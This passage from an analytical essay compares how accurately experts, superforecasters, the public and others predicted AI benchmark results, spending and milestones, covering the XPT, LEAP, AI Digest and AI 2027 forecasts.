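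Real lists of questions can favour one view of AI progress without anyone intending it. Organisers like benchmarks because they produce a clear number quickly, and they naturally pick ones on which current systems still score poorly, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that top systems get close to full marks, within two years of release. Sometimes organisers openly choose questions to suit one view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI systems automate AI research and their abilities then surge. The survey is a sensible way to check whether that view is coming true, but a sceptic would probably have asked more about company profits or national productivity.

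One remedy is to draw questions at random from a pool to which each side has contributed, and to report the results for each kind of question separately. Before seeing how a faulty question affects the scores, organisers should also decide whether to drop it. LEAP dropped a question about AI in schools because respondents had understood it in opposite ways.

### Scoring forecasts when nothing resolves

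Some questions won't resolve for decades, and some never will, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Forecasts on these questions can be scored against what a panel says, or will say, instead of against an observed event. This is called intersubjective resolution. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested one version in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divided people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and asked each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

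Predicting another team's median is meant to lead forecasters to their best guess about the truth, provided the other team is competent, careful and has the same evidence. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win money only if they all agree. They could all win by writing zero. But if the others know that one of the three always does the work properly, they have to do the work as well to match that person's answer.

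In their model, forecasters care both about being right, with weight a, and about matching the others, with weight b. The best answer is then

(a × own estimate + b × expected answer of the others) / (a + b)

Someone who expects the others to reach the same estimate should report it. The method works less well when forecasters know something the others don't. Suppose a company researcher has seen an unreleased system and gives some event a 40% chance, but expects the other team to say 10%. If the score weights matching the other team three times as heavily as being right, the researcher's best answer is 17.5%, which loses most of the private knowledge. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That seems fine for obscure articles, but I would not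 expect it to work for company secrets, which people are unlikely to find by searching.

The method can also go wrong if forecasters are lazy, secretly coordinate with a friend on the other team, or adjust their answers because they think the other team is biased. Karger and colleagues propose anonymous teams, visible contributions to group discussion and more than two teams as safeguards.

They also ran a randomised experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the actual outcomes, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which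 used people's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored on actual outcomes. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as scoring against real outcomes, at least on short-term questions with plenty of public data. Questions about AI in 2050 are very different, and nobody can run the same check on them.

A second study shows that agreement between two independent teams isn't enough to establish accuracy, because they can share the same mistake. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 were reported. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had been reported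 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* to use such methods for long-range scenarios and for judging the quality of explanations. These methods are less suitable for deciding which of two groups is right. If superforecasters provide the reference answer, experts who disagree with them and say so will score badly whatever happens. Superforecasters would have the same problem if experts provided the reference answer. The scores can still measure how well each group understands the other.

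### The LEAP question about slow and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems match or surpass the best humans in most domains, while in the slow one they are capable assistants. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

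When the report came out on 10 November 2025, it presented these figures as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected on 20 November that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

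The share of panelists a respondent expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the chance that respondent gives rapid progress. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and thinks that 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid and 20% would choose it even if it weren't. The expected share is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. Another respondent, who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct, would give the same answer only if they gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Both answers would affect the published average in the same way, so it doesn't show which chance a respondent had in mind.

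Bouchard also compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, because the experts will surely agree once it has happened. LEAP scores such questions by squared error, so the best answer would be 51%. But respondents would have to know the scoring rule and work out its consequences, and it seems unlikely that many did. The instructions made the question less clear by also asking people to select the scenario that best represented their own views. Correcting the report could not show which question each person had answered.

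One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that predicting the panel's verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise have no agreed answer. Organisers can keep this advantage by asking for a probability directly. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. This is a probability of a definite event, although it still combines what AI will do with how the panel will judge it. Also asking respondents for their own probability of AGI would help to separate the two. It would also help with comparing the groups, because the experts are partly predicting their own votes.

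## Who was more accurate in the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters?

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Many questions were about risks up to 2100, but some had much earlier deadlines and now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of these in September 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

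### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in a post on biological risks that the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some other accounts swap the two numbers. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that they wanted people who publish on their subject, or who work in industry and have a strong record on questions at the frontier of AI or biological risk. He also said that people could volunteer through an online form with questions about their views on existential risk. The AI experts were therefore probably more interested in catastrophes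 than AI researchers usually are.

The 80 experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate, and some studied existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 23 AI specialists answered a survey after the tournament, so at least that many took part. Everyone had to forecast the main risks, but they had to answer only a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions. On the AI questions for which Hadshar gives numbers, only five to nine AI specialists replied, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters.

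With so few AI specialists, the group's median depends heavily on who answers. In the tournament, five AI specialists gave a median chance of 25% that the world economy would, in some year before 2100, be at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. In the survey afterwards, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% among 34 people to 3% among 78. The specialists' median probably fell because the five in the tournament were unusual. The survey also offered no prizes, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was under way, but ChatGPT would hardly have made AI specialists expect less growth.

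The forecasts were also not fully independent, because participants discussed the questions with members of the other group before giving their final answers. Karger said that the organisers reported final forecasts because too few people had answered the shorter-range questions at the start, and called this a flaw of the project. If the discussion brought the groups closer together, the final forecasts understate how far apart the groups would have been without it.

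All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Clancy counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, probably because many covered several dates. The 38 that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

### The four AI results

The institute gives both groups' forecasts for the Olympiad gold medal and for language models' scores on three benchmarks. The benchmarks are MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Models scored much higher on all three than either group had expected.

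The percentages in this table are the chances each group gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Brier scores treat each result as a "yes" to a yes-or-no question.

| | Experts: forecast | Experts: Brier score | Superforecasters: forecast | Superforecasters: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
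| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts were closer every time, but on every question even they scored worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% earns.

The measure is a little unfair to both groups, though. Forecasters seem to have predicted a score or a year, and the percentages are presumably the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, or a date at least as early. Someone whose median estimate was exactly right would have given that result only a 50% chance. By this standard, the experts' forecast for QuALITY was almost perfect, and their forecast for MATH was too low but not absurd. Yes-or-no scoring would also have given a perfect score to someone who expected every model to get every question right. It still ranks the groups correctly here, because all eight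 forecasts were below 50% and the higher forecast on each question was always more accurate.

A likelihood ratio shows how strongly the results favour one set of forecasts over the other. It is the probability that one group gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other group gave. For MATH it is 21.4/9.3, or about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the experts. For the other three it is 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, one could multiply these together:

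2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The experts' forecasts implied about a 1 in 500 chance that all four things would happen, and the superforecasters' implied about 1 in 32,000. Someone who had trusted both sets equally beforehand should now be more than 98% confident in the experts' forecasts.

But the results were not independent, because better reasoning helped language models on all four tests. If the four results amount to a single observation about language models, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.8 to 1, as for a typical single question, and the same person should be about 74% confident in the experts. If the correlation between the questions is instead 0.3, the four count as about two under the formula for clustered questions, and the ratio is roughly 9 to 1. Even 0.3 seems low for four tests of much the same abilities, so the true ratio is probably nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.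 The results therefore favour the experts on AI progress, but not very strongly.

The likelihood ratio also compares the groups only with each other. A forecaster who had given each result a 90% chance would have had a likelihood ratio of more than 300 to 1 over the experts, again assuming the results were independent.

### Why the experts led on AI but not overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Of the several groups into which the institute divided participants, the most accurate was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would rank at about the 57th percentile in the least accurate group.

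Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant and would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. This suggests that forecasting practice and knowledge of a field can each improve accuracy a lot, though taking part in a months-long tournament with prizes may also have helped.

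Simple baselines that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend did better than the public, and individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat them either. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" baseline, but they didn't beat the trend baseline.

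A lead on AI questions can easily be hidden in a total like this. The experts' advantage on the four AI results was 0.24 per question. If the groups had tied on the other 34 questions, the average advantage over all 38 would have been only 0.025. Assuming, as in the earlier calculation, that the difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 500 independent questions to detect a gap of that size reliably. The institute used a different scale and scored individuals, so these figures are only a rough guide, but 38 questions are clearly too few. On many of the 38, the groups' scores could barely differ. If one group gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance, the other gives it 3%, and none occurs, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001.

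The groups differed in accuracy on the other questions, however. The experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The difference between the groups was larger for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Plants captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

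One explanation for both the AI and the climate results is that experts expected more change in their own fields than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI, where progress was unusually fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where progress was disappointing. People who choose to work on a technology may well be optimistic about it, and they also hear early about promising projects, some of which fail or come years late.

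The AI forecasts give some support to this. The experts' probabilities were between two and four times as high as the superforecasters' on every question, and both groups rated the QuALITY result most likely and the Olympiad gold least likely. So the two groups seem to have largely agreed on which tests were hard, with the experts mainly expecting faster progress on all of them. If the experts had known something specific about, say, mathematical reasoning, their lead would probably have been concentrated there.

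Still, the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so their forecasts may have different explanations. The AI experts may have had good reasons to expect fast progress, such as knowing how regularly language models had improved as companies trained them with more computing power, while the climate experts may have just made a mistake. Distinguishing good reasons from general optimism would require AI questions on which progress was slower than expected. If the AI experts had also given too high a probability to fast progress on those questions, their success on the four results would look more like optimism that happened to be right.

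### Spending, chips and algorithms

The groups also disagreed about spending on computing, which drives AI progress. The organisers asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run had already cost $60 million in 2023. The question covered all experiments up to the deadline, so if Epoch AI is right, the answer was at least $60 million. That would make the superforecasters' median at least $25 million too low, and the experts' either exactly right or too low as well.

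Teams with low forecasts generally took current costs and added a modest amount. Some argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting spending, and that a shortage of text would lead companies to train smaller models. Teams with higher forecasts started from what large technology companies could afford if they thought AI was worth the money. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar adds that experiments with unreleased models also counted, but that the teams' written arguments don't mention this. Someone working at an AI company would probably have considered those experiments.

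Specialists can also forecast too high. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had built a well-known model of when AI might transform the economy, and forecast in 2020 that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2023, the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, while Cotra's was about 17 times the current estimate, though spending had up to two more years to reach her figure. By then, she had become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion so soon.

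Lack of technical knowledge clearly hurt some participants' forecasts of chip prices. They relied on old data and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Cotra's forecast was closer, although it allowed for large companies' discounts, while the tournament question was about retail prices.

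Algorithms also matter, because better ones need less computing power for the same result. The organisers asked how efficiently programs would learn to classify images, compared with AlexNet, a system from 2012. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 to 2030 implied that efficiency would grow by 23% to 58% a year, and the experts' implied 41% to 70%. Epoch AI's range, based on past trends in language and image systems, was about 60% to about 350%. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the computing power needed had been halving every nine months. The superforecasters' median implied a halving about every 19 months.

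This makes the experts look closer again, but their official score could differ. Some teams answered this question using a list of results kept by OpenAI, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted a new entry. Some participants therefore forecast no improvement. If the answer depends on that list, those participants could be scored as the most accurate even though algorithms improved quickly.

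Only five or six AI specialists answered the questions on spending, chips and algorithms, so Hadshar's comparisons used the forecasts of all 14 to 21 experts who answered them. Because about a third of these experts worked in other fields, such as nuclear weapons or biosecurity, their forecasts can't show how much knowledge of AI helps.

Small differences in these inputs can greatly change long-range forecasts. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest experiment to grow by 6% to 11% a year from 2024 to 2050, and the experts expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%. Hadshar put each set of forecasts into a model by Epoch AI that estimates when AI will transform the economy. The median date was 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch AI's own. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than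 any other input.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance, the median forecast of just five AI specialists, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. The experts' Brier score on this question will be 0.15 better than the superforecasters' if Bostrom does affirm it, and 0.008 worse if he doesn't.

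## Which groups came closest in other forecasts of AI progress?

The experts' lead in the 2022 tournament rests on four test results that probably had the same cause. Other people have forecast AI progress over longer periods, in larger numbers or more recently, and many of their forecasts can now be checked.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the oldest large set of forecasts, from a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and beating people at the video game StarCraft. Patrick Levermore scored the median answers in early 2023 and got a Brier score of 0.21. The researchers had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then, and Levermore judged that it had reached 10. Moving all their dates much earlier or much later would have made the score worse, so they had the overall pace about right. They seem to have been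 worse at predicting which milestones would come first, since giving all 32 the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. However, choosing 31% would have required knowing in advance how many milestones AI would reach.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered forecasters cash prizes for predicting benchmark scores. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, up from about 7%, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters hadn't expected about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high, so at least one specialist would have been further off. The forecasters slightly overestimated how well models would resist deliberately misleading images.

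Neither exercise put different groups side by side. The LEAP panel does.

### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years, repeating some questions to see how opinions change. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably better at forecasting than a random sample of the public.

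The experts are fairly eminent, with professors making up more than half of the computer scientists and about four-fifths of the economists. But those who took part differed from the wider group invited. Among the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk, compared with 14% of those invited. These figures include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Only 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute gives more weight to under-represented groups, which hardly changes the results. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much someone enjoys thinking about the future of AI.

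On most numerical questions, respondents give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. But the average forecasts of the four kinds of expert differ little.

### What LEAP's groups expected and what happened

The institute has not yet published a full accuracy report on LEAP, but Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has made a first comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

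The table gives the medians that the institute's summaries and Todd quote.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | at least 33% |
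| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | – | – | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. When the panel answered, the institute listed the best score as 19%. The three-part answers can be scored with a rule that works like the Brier score for quantities. At each level, the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome. It is multiplied by the level (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) if the outcome was higher than the answer, and by one minus the level if it was lower. The experts' median answers for the end of 2025 were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, so their penalty is

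0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 9.4

The public's answers were 20%, 27% and 35%, which gives

0.25 × 20.7 + 0.5 × 13.7 + 0.75 × 5.7 ≈ 16.3

The experts were clearly closer than the public. They weren't badly wrong either, since the outcome fell just inside the range they gave a 50% chance.

Over the next nine months, however, scores rose faster than the panel expected. The median expert thought there was only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports 94% by September 2026. Part of the jump may come from changes to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrections alone could have raised scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. They can hardly explain the whole rise from about 40% to 94%, but the later scores come from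 a different version of the test than the one the panel had in mind.

On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on its post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, luck can change the score a lot. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15. Either score was already well above the 14% forecast for 2026 before that year began.

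The METR time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. The public's median forecast for it has already proved too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians probably will too. Todd had predicted six hours for 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If Todd is right, the superforecasters will have been the closest of the three groups.

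The experts may have underestimated the share of work hours assisted by AI only because they started from an outdated number, and they may have overestimated its growth. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction market, gives their median forecasts as 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The institute had told them that the share was 2% in late 2024, so they expected it to double in about a year. But Murphy and colleagues note that the study behind the 2% figure was later revised, and now puts the share for late 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is about 40%, much less than doubling.

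Todd's ranking therefore holds up for the public, but less well for superforecasters, whose medians were about the same as the experts' on FrontierMath and slightly higher on the METR question. In 2022, the experts gave two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters to the AI results that came true. That gap has mostly disappeared in LEAP, although when the two groups differ, the experts usually expect more progress.

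One reason may be that superforecasters changed their minds faster. The institute twice asked the panel to rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which halved the difference. LEAP's background figures may have helped too. Its participants were given the latest scores and had an hour and a half to think, so they needed less prior knowledge of AI than the 2022 participants did.

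### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, only one of which had been solved by 2025. In August and September 2025, just after AI systems had reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

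Todd reports that in September 2026, after about a year, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow.

Given what happened in mathematics, the median expert's forecast of 10% for the earliest date has a Brier score of (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The other two groups would score about the same, so the biggest event the panel has forecast so far barely separates the groups. It separates individuals much better, because a tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% for the earliest date (a score of 0.31 or better) and a quarter gave 3% or less (0.94 or worse). Todd's own forecast of 7%, which he calls "woefully off", scores 0.86. The experts' 20% for 2030 scores 0.64, and their 60% for 2040 scores 0.16.

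The official score could turn out the opposite way. Under the rules given by Murphy and colleagues, the answer is "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that someone has found a solution. If the AI provided substantial assistance, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven years. It might acknowledge a solution sooner, but Todd writes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. If the institute reports no solution by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast will receive an excellent score of 0.01. Many of the panelists with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, so they may have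 been predicting a delay in official recognition rather than slow progress in mathematics.

Others gave reasons about mathematics, and these turned out badly. Some pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, so the median forecast of 10% was close to what one would get by ignoring AI. One specialist wrote that the current generation of AI did not seem able to do such creative work at all. Another quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. The panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, though the Navier–Stokes solution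 came from OpenAI.

According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences expected a much longer wait when surveyed in December 2024. Their median forecast for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The median LEAP expert's probability passed 50% in the late 2030s, around 16 years earlier. LEAP's experts don't deserve credit for all of that difference, because they answered after the Olympiad result and their question also counted solutions in which AI only assisted.

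### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A group with unusual opinions about AI forecast one year's benchmark results rather well. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, invited its followers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In that period OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so later respondents knew much more than earlier ones.

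Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These opinions are common among AI safety specialists, though not all respondents worked in that field.

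| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
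| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, the AI Digest respondents, who were followers of a newsletter, came closer than LEAP's panel, which included many professors. The AI Digest respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025, while LEAP's median expert forecast 31% about half a year later, with more information about the year. The AI Digest respondents' starting point helped them, because many had seen the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3, whereas LEAP gave its panel the 19% that Epoch AI had measured in its own tests.

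Their forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing a high score, which would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The companies published high scores anyway. Other respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extend the trend.

The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The low forecast on weapons is surprising for people so worried about AI. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but a model could also reach the higher rating by giving real help to people with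 only basic training.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents' forecasts of public concern were about three times too high. Those who expected very advanced AI before 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

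### The record of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, work on preventing harm from AI, so the scenario is an example of safety specialists making forecasts with specific dates. Critics generally thought the dates were far too early.

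Eighteen months later, events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, according to the group's own estimate, which Todd cites. At that pace, an event the scenario places 18 months after publication would happen after 20 to 26 months. Todd counts this among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

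Progress a little behind the scenario counts only slightly against its authors' forecasts, because they described the course of events they thought most likely, not their median date. The most likely date can be years earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks delays could be very long. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's own median for AGI was at one time around 2031.

The record still has weaknesses. The forecasters graded their own work, and a scenario has no probabilities to score. Someone also has to decide how much each of its many connected details counts. Most importantly, the boldest prediction in *AI 2027* is that abilities will surge after AI takes over AI research, and good forecasts of benchmarks and revenue in the first 18 months are only indirect evidence for that. A forecaster could be right about the steady part of a trend and still be wrong that it will accelerate sharply.

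### Knowledge, or a fast period?

In most of these comparisons, the group that expected more progress came closer, so, as with the 2022 results, it is hard to tell whether knowledge or optimism made its forecasts more accurate. Raising each of LEAP's median expert forecasts by half, which requires no knowledge of the subject, gives 46.5% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 21% for LiveCodeBench Pro and 6% for work hours. All three are closer to the outcomes than the experts' forecasts were.

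The same rule would have failed badly on other questions. It would have turned the AI Digest forecast for SWE-Bench Verified into an impossible 132%, and its forecast of public concern into 3%, five times the real figure. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and there have been none. More enthusiastic forecasts were therefore not always more accurate, though they were less accurate on only a few questions.

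Todd's explanation of his errors suggests what knowledge would have helped. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also came to think that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who treat the first rise as a gain of only two points will forecast far too little progress. One LEAP panelist avoided this mistake by looking at older tests. MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, so the panelist thought FrontierMath scores could plausibly rise from 19% to 70% or 80% by 2028. The rise in MATH scores, which Steinhardt's forecasters had failed to predict, was by then public information.

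The outcomes also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because better reasoning in language models probably drove most of them, as it did in the 2022 tournament. The groups differed in size and in how much time they spent. A difference as small as 3.4 versus 3.5 hours means nothing. Todd also scored questions he had forecast himself, and he had argued publicly in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He is open about his misses, but a sceptic might have picked other questions.

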